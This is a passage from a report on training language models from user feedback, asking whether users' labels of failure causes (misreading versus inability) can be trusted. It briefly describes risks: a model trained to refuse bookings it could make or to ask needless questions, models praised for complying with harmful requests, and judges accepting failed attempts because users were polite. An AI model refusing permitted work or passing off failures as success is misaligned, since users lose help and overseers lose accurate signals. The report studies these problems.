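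score of a token = log [ P(token | request and next message) / P(token | request) ]

Both probabilities also depend on the tokens before it. In their example, a user asks for a yes or no, gets a whole sentence and complains. With the complaint in its context, the model gives the extra words a lower probability, and training then makes such words less likely. If a word's probability fell from 0.6 to 0.15, its score would be log(0.15/0.6), or −1.39.

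An explanation of what was wrong with a response rules out some answers, but the model still has to find the right one. One way to use the explanation is to have the model revise its response. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) describes another, which is to train the model to produce responses that would receive a given comment, and then ask it for responses that would receive a favourable one.

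An attribution instead shows the developer whether the model needs practice at using what people said earlier, practice at the task itself, or training in when to ask questions, without describing a better response.

This could matter even when the user has supplied a correction. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) mentions a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. A model trained on that correction might start making everyone's pasta vegan. A developer who knew that the request had left out the user's diet would train the model to ask about diet, or to remember this user's. Don-Yehiya and her colleagues used a model to filter out such personal feedback, and it classified only 48% of the feedback they had found in real conversations as feedback that should apply to everyone.

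### What a wrong label does

Suppose the woman blames the ticket to Maine on the assistant's lack of ability. If the developer responds by giving the model more practice at booking flights, which it could already do, it will still ignore what people said ten minutes ago. Training it to admit its limits would be worse, because it will start refusing to book flights it could have booked.

If an airline blocks an assistant from buying a ticket and the user blames a misunderstanding, a developer who trains the model on her explanation teaches it to doubt a correct interpretation. The model may then ask needless questions or look for hidden meanings in plain requests, and it still can't buy the ticket.

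Bad labels can easily get into training data. *When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (2026) describes an attempt to train a model on its own failures, which the researchers found by comparing its answers about images with stored labels. They checked 100 of these apparent failures and found that the model was wrong in 45, the label was wrong in 37, and the other 18 were ambiguous. Training on the 37 mislabeled cases would have taught the model to contradict the images. Wrong labels are especially common among collected failures, because a correct answer looks like a failure when the label is wrong. Users' complaints probably have the same problem, since some will come from people who misjudged a good answer.

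Even a well-supported explanation of an error may not lead to a fix. *Plausible Is Not Proven* (2026) tested explanations for the errors of models that estimate depth from a single photograph. The best-supported explanation was that the models fail at the boundaries of objects. But when the researchers gave boundaries more weight in training, boundary errors fell in the training regions and rose on test images, at every weight they tried.

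### A correct total made of wrong labels

A developer might check users' explanations by comparing totals, and this can go badly wrong. Take 1,000 failures, of which 300 are misreadings and 700 are inabilities. Users recognise half of the misreadings and 80% of the inabilities. (All these numbers are invented.)

| True cause | Users said misreading | Users said inability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
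| Misreading | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Inability | 140 | 560 | 700 |
| Total | 290 | 710 | 1,000 |

Only 150 of the 290 failures that users label as misreadings (52%) are actually misreadings, although the total is close to the true number of 300. If the developer uses those 290 failures to teach the model interpretation, almost half of the training examples will be requests that it had interpreted correctly. The other 150 actual misreadings will be used to teach skills instead.

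The total looks right because users missed 150 misreadings and wrongly reported 140, so the errors nearly cancel. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports a real case of errors cancelling, with an AI judge instead of users. The judge made 8 errors in one direction and 16 in the other, which shifted the overall rate by only four percentage points.

Sometimes the total is all a developer needs, for instance to decide whether to spend next year's budget on interpretation or on tools. In that case there is a standard correction. Write *θ* for the true share of misreadings, *q*₁ for the share of misreadings that users recognise, and *q*₀ for the share of inabilities that they recognise. The share of failures that users call misreadings, *p*, includes the misreadings they recognise and the inabilities they get wrong:

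*p* = *q*₁*θ* + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − *θ*) = (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)*θ* + (1 − *q*₀).

Solving for *θ* gives

*θ* = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way for AI judges. In the example it gives 0.09 / 0.3 = 30%, which barely changes the users' figure. The correction is larger when the users' errors don't cancel out. If 600 of the 1,000 failures were misreadings, the same users would report only 380, and the formula would correct that 38% to 60%.

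The formula fails if *q*₀ + *q*₁ = 1. Users who recognised 20% of misreadings and 80% of inabilities would say "misreading" 20% of the time whichever had happened, so their reports would contain no information about the total. When the sum is close to 1, the correction is unstable, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns. Even in the example, where the denominator is 0.3, an error of one percentage point in *p* changes the answer by more than three points.

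Small audits make this worse. Suppose the developer estimates *q*₀ from 20 inabilities whose cause experts have confirmed. If the true rate is 80%, users should get about 16 right, but about one time in five they will get 14 or fewer. At 14, the formula gives −5% as the share of failures that are misreadings. The recommender study had this problem with a set of film recommendations, where one of the two rates was estimated from three labels. Three of its four corrected figures were below zero.

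The correction also assumes that the error rates hold for the people it is applied to. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to count how often two reviews of a scientific paper made similar points. The researchers measured the error rates on pairs that included an AI review and also applied them to pairs of human reviews. They call the assumption that the rates hold for human pairs "plausible but untested".

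The correction doesn't fix any individual label, no matter how well it works. Training uses the labels one at a time, and 140 of the 290 are still wrong.

### Asking more people

The obvious remedy is to have several people judge each failure and go with the majority. The Marquis de Condorcet worked out in 1785 when this helps. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out, his theorem assumes that the judges choose between two answers, that each is right with the same probability *a*, above one half, and that their errors are independent. A majority is then right more often than a single judge, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. For five judges,

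P(majority right) = 10*a*³(1 − *a*)² + 5*a*⁴(1 − *a*) + *a*⁵.

If five independent judges are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time (0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168). If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time, which is worse than a single judge.

In the invented example, users' accuracy depends on the cause of the failure. They recognise exactly half of the misreadings, and taking the majority answer of five users would not improve on that. But it would raise the share of inabilities identified correctly from 80% to 94%. About 191 failures would then be labelled as misreadings, and 150 of those labels (79%) would be right. The labels would be much more accurate, yet the total would fall from 290 to 191, much further from the true number of 300. This is another reason not to judge labels by their total.

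Independence is the harder condition to meet, because shared biases don't average out. Shared evidence has a similar effect even on unbiased people. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) proves that, as jurors are added, the accuracy of their majority approaches only the probability that the evidence isn't misleading.

For example, five people might read a transcript in which the assistant says it has no booking tool, although it has one. Suppose that transcripts point to the true cause 75% of the time, and that each person reads them correctly 90% of the time. One person is then right in 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of cases (the second term covers people who misread a misleading transcript and are right by luck). That is the same 70% as before, but a majority of five is now right just under 75% of the time instead of 84%, and adding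 more readers cannot raise this above 75%. The developer would do better to spend the money on different evidence, such as a log or a rerun.

A stricter rule is to accept a label only when at least four of the five people agree. If the judges were independent and each right 70% of the time, this would leave 44% of failures without a label, and 94% of the accepted labels would be right. With the shared transcripts, accuracy would stay at 75%, because people also agree about the misleading transcripts.

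### What training on user feedback has achieved

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested whether the content of a complaint is useful in training, beyond the fact that somebody complained. They took conversations from the public collections WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M in which users had objected to an answer, and had GPT-4o-mini write a better answer, either after reading the complaint or after seeing only the original request. They then trained two small and now very old models, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 conversations at a time.

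The table compares the two versions on MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short questions, and WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users.

| Model and source of conversations | MT-Bench, request only | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, request only | WildBench, with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
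| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

When the complaints were used in training, three of the four MT-Bench scores rose and every WildBench score fell. Vicuna ended below the 26.0 it had scored on WildBench before any training. Mistral stayed far above its starting score of −19.0, but it was learning from a much stronger model. Training only on whether the feedback was positive or negative, which is close to using ratings, gave mixed results. Praise was a doubtful guide, partly because some users praised models for complying with harmful requests.

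Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, and that a model trained to guess what users want but haven't said may follow clear instructions less closely. They didn't test this. If they are right, labelling too many failures as misreadings would probably cause this kind of damage.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues reply that the feedback is good and the evaluation is flawed. They had a model plant errors in 2,000 answers to hard questions, for instance by changing a database command so that it deleted all users instead of only the inactive ones. Other models then revised the answers, with or without feedback that explained the fix. Gemini 3 Flash repaired 95.6% of the errors with feedback and 86.3% without it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B repaired 77.9% with feedback and 42.7% without it. On 1,000 complaints from real conversations, feedback raised the repair rate from 70%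 to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen.

They then took only the cases where the revision with feedback had fixed the problem and the other had not, and used a stronger model to judge which revision was better. On Gemini's revisions, the judge chose the one that fixed the problem in 55% of cases with planted errors and 34% of cases from real conversations, and it seems to have favoured changes of style. The figures for real conversations are less reliable, because the automatic check on whether a revision had solved the problem agreed poorly with human annotators on those conversations (a kappa of 0.24, against 0.81 for the planted errors).

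This is a serious objection to using AI judges to compare answers, and GPT-4 scored both benchmarks that Liu and colleagues used. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised answers without training a model, so they haven't shown that the judge caused the losses on WildBench.

Neither team tested cause labels. Don-Yehiya and colleagues came closest, comparing three levels of feedback on a smaller sample. Qwen repaired 49% of the errors with no feedback, 60% when told only that something was wrong, 66% when told what was wrong and 81% when told how to fix it. The three levels roughly match a bad rating, a statement of what was wrong and a correction, but none includes why the error happened.

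Users' corrections can already help train a model, even when nobody identifies the cause of the mistake. When Kleine Buening and colleagues applied their method to 14,000 real conversations, Qwen3-8B improved on all five of their main measures, though mostly by one to three points. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained eight points on one test and lost about one on hard mathematics and coding. The method can only teach a model what it is able to do once it has read the user's reply, so it suits misreadings and underspecified requests better than inabilities, such as being unable to count letters.

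All of this assumes that users know when a request has failed. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had a small language model shop in a simulated store by day and trained it each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. In 20 of the runs, the judge was a second model that saw only the request and a simulated user's reaction. This judge sometimes accepted a failed attempt because the user was polite about it, for example when a shopper who left with nothing said thanks for trying. In seven of these runs, the model was trained on a failed attempt on the first night, and six of the seven ended the two weeks with scores of 3 or less out of 100.

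Kongsilp also tried a customer-service simulation in which customers couldn't see whether the agent had changed their booking. In it, 80% of the lessons were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. The judge had read the customers correctly, but the customers didn't know the agent had failed. The cause of a failure is usually harder to see than the failure itself, so this problem should affect attributions at least as much.

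### What people could have said

To learn from someone's answer, a machine also has to assume which other answers they could have given. Robotics researchers call a mistake in this assumption choice-set misspecification. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, illustrate it with a shopper who buys a small, expensive packet of peanuts because she never noticed the larger, cheaper one. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she prefers to pay more for fewer peanuts.

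The robots in this research use a formula for how people choose. If *C* is the set of options and *r*(*c*) is how much the person values option *c*, then

P(*c* | *r*, *C*) = exp(*βr*(*c*)) / Σ exp(*βr*(*c*′)),

where the sum runs over every option *c*′ in *C*, and a larger *β* means that people pick their favourite more reliably. The robot observes the choice and works backwards to *r*, so a wrong *C* leads to a wrong *r*.

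Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, consider a person who steers a robot arm by joystick to teach it to carry coffee, but spills most of the cup. The robot has to decide whether she meant to spill the coffee or couldn't keep it level. The roles are the reverse of those in this report, where a person has to decide whether an AI misunderstood the task or couldn't do it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that she spills 75% of the coffee, and that before watching her the robot assigns equal probability to her wanting to spill it and her wanting to keep it in the cup. Let *β* = 4. If the robot's model assumes she could have spilled 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, the robot then assigns an 88% probability to her wanting to spill it. If the model includes only the options she really had, 75% and 100%, the robot assigns a 73% probability to her wanting to keep it in the cup.

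The two papers disagree about which error is safer. Freedman and colleagues simulated routes through small grids with patches of lava and sorted a robot's possible errors about a person's options into five classes. Most classes did little harm on average. In the worst class, the robot assumed that the person could have shown a better route when she couldn't, and also left out some of the routes she could have shown. Her choice could then be the worst one on the robot's list, and the robot would learn the opposite of what she wanted. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large set of options, which makes this combination of errors less likely.

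Jonnavittula and Losey recommend assuming a small set of options. They prove that, in the worst case, a robot that overestimates what people can do becomes certain of the wrong goal, while one that underestimates it learns nothing. When ten students used a joystick, the robot that assumed a small set also inferred the goals more accurately than one that assumed the students could show it anything. This finding and that of Freedman and colleagues can both be right, because Freedman and colleagues mostly averaged over randomly generated sets, while Jonnavittula and Losey's proof concerns the worst case for people who always pick their best option.

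Neither paper is about statements of cause, but the same problem applies to them. Someone who picks "it couldn't do it" on a form with two options hasn't ruled out "I left something out". An open question doesn't fully solve this, because people can only name causes that occur to them, and few probably thought of Alexa converting "Christmas" into a date. A developer should therefore count an answer as evidence only against causes the person probably considered. Jonnavittula and Losey's worst cases suggest caution, since ignoring an explanation does less harm than confidently learning the wrong lesson from it.

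### Checking explanations before using them

The procedure below is an untested proposal that draws on these results. First, the developer audits a random sample of requests, with experts using logs and reruns to establish what happened. The sample should come from all requests, not just those that led to complaints, because some users thank an assistant that has failed and others complain about one that hasn't.

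The experts should make their own judgements before they see the users' explanations. In the recommender study, people checking the AI judge's work could see its verdict on the form, which makes them more likely to agree with it.

The audit also has to include enough cases of each cause. If users recognise half of the misreadings, the standard error of that estimate is 11 percentage points with 20 audited misreadings and 5 with 100. A random sample may contain few misreadings, so the developer will probably have to look for more. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) offers a method for adaptively allocating the audited cases to make the corrected total more precise.

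Next, the developer makes a confusion matrix for each group of users, such as newcomers and people who use the product every day, because a pooled matrix can mislead. Suppose that the users in the earlier example are newcomers, and that daily users recognise only 40% of misreadings but 90% of inabilities. If misreadings also make up 30% of daily users' failures, these users will label 19% of their failures as misreadings. Correcting that figure with the newcomers' error rates would give −3%, while using the daily users' own rates gives the true 30%. The developer can also use the matrices to decide which labels to keep. Among daily users, 63% of the "misreading" labels would be right, compared with 52% among newcomers.

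The form should let people say that they don't know, and the developer should then leave the cause blank. If 50 of the 150 people who correctly reported a misreading had chosen this option, along with 100 of the 140 who wrongly reported one, 71% of the remaining labels would be right, but only 140 would remain. Kongsilp's experiments suggest that losing labels does matter. With a stricter version of the judge, which ignored unclear reactions, four of five runs stayed close for two weeks to a model trained on the true outcomes. But the judge accepted only about two lessons a day, and by day 60 those four runs had lost most of what they had gained. Kongsilp doesn't know whether the shortage of lessons caused the decline.

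The last step is to find out whether the causes add anything to corrections. The developer trains copies of the same model on the same failures, for the same length of time:

- one on the corrections alone
- one on the corrections and the users' causes
- one on the corrections and the causes that the experts established
- one on the corrections and the users' causes, shuffled at random among the failures

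The shuffled version is a control, because sorting failures into different kinds of training might help or hurt even if the sorting is arbitrary. *Plausible Is Not Proven* recommends random controls like this for any proposed remedy.

The test should use new requests, with separate results for misreadings, tasks the model could not do, and underspecified requests. It should also include plain requests that the model already handled well, in case it has learned to second-guess them. People or automatic checks should decide whether each request succeeded, since an AI judge may miss the improvements that the feedback produced.

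Developers should first try training on the experts' causes on a small scale. If a model trained on them does no better than one trained on corrections alone, there is little reason to ask users for causes. If it does better but the users' causes don't help, the users' explanations are too inaccurate as they stand, and the developer can work on showing people more of what the assistant did before asking them what went wrong.
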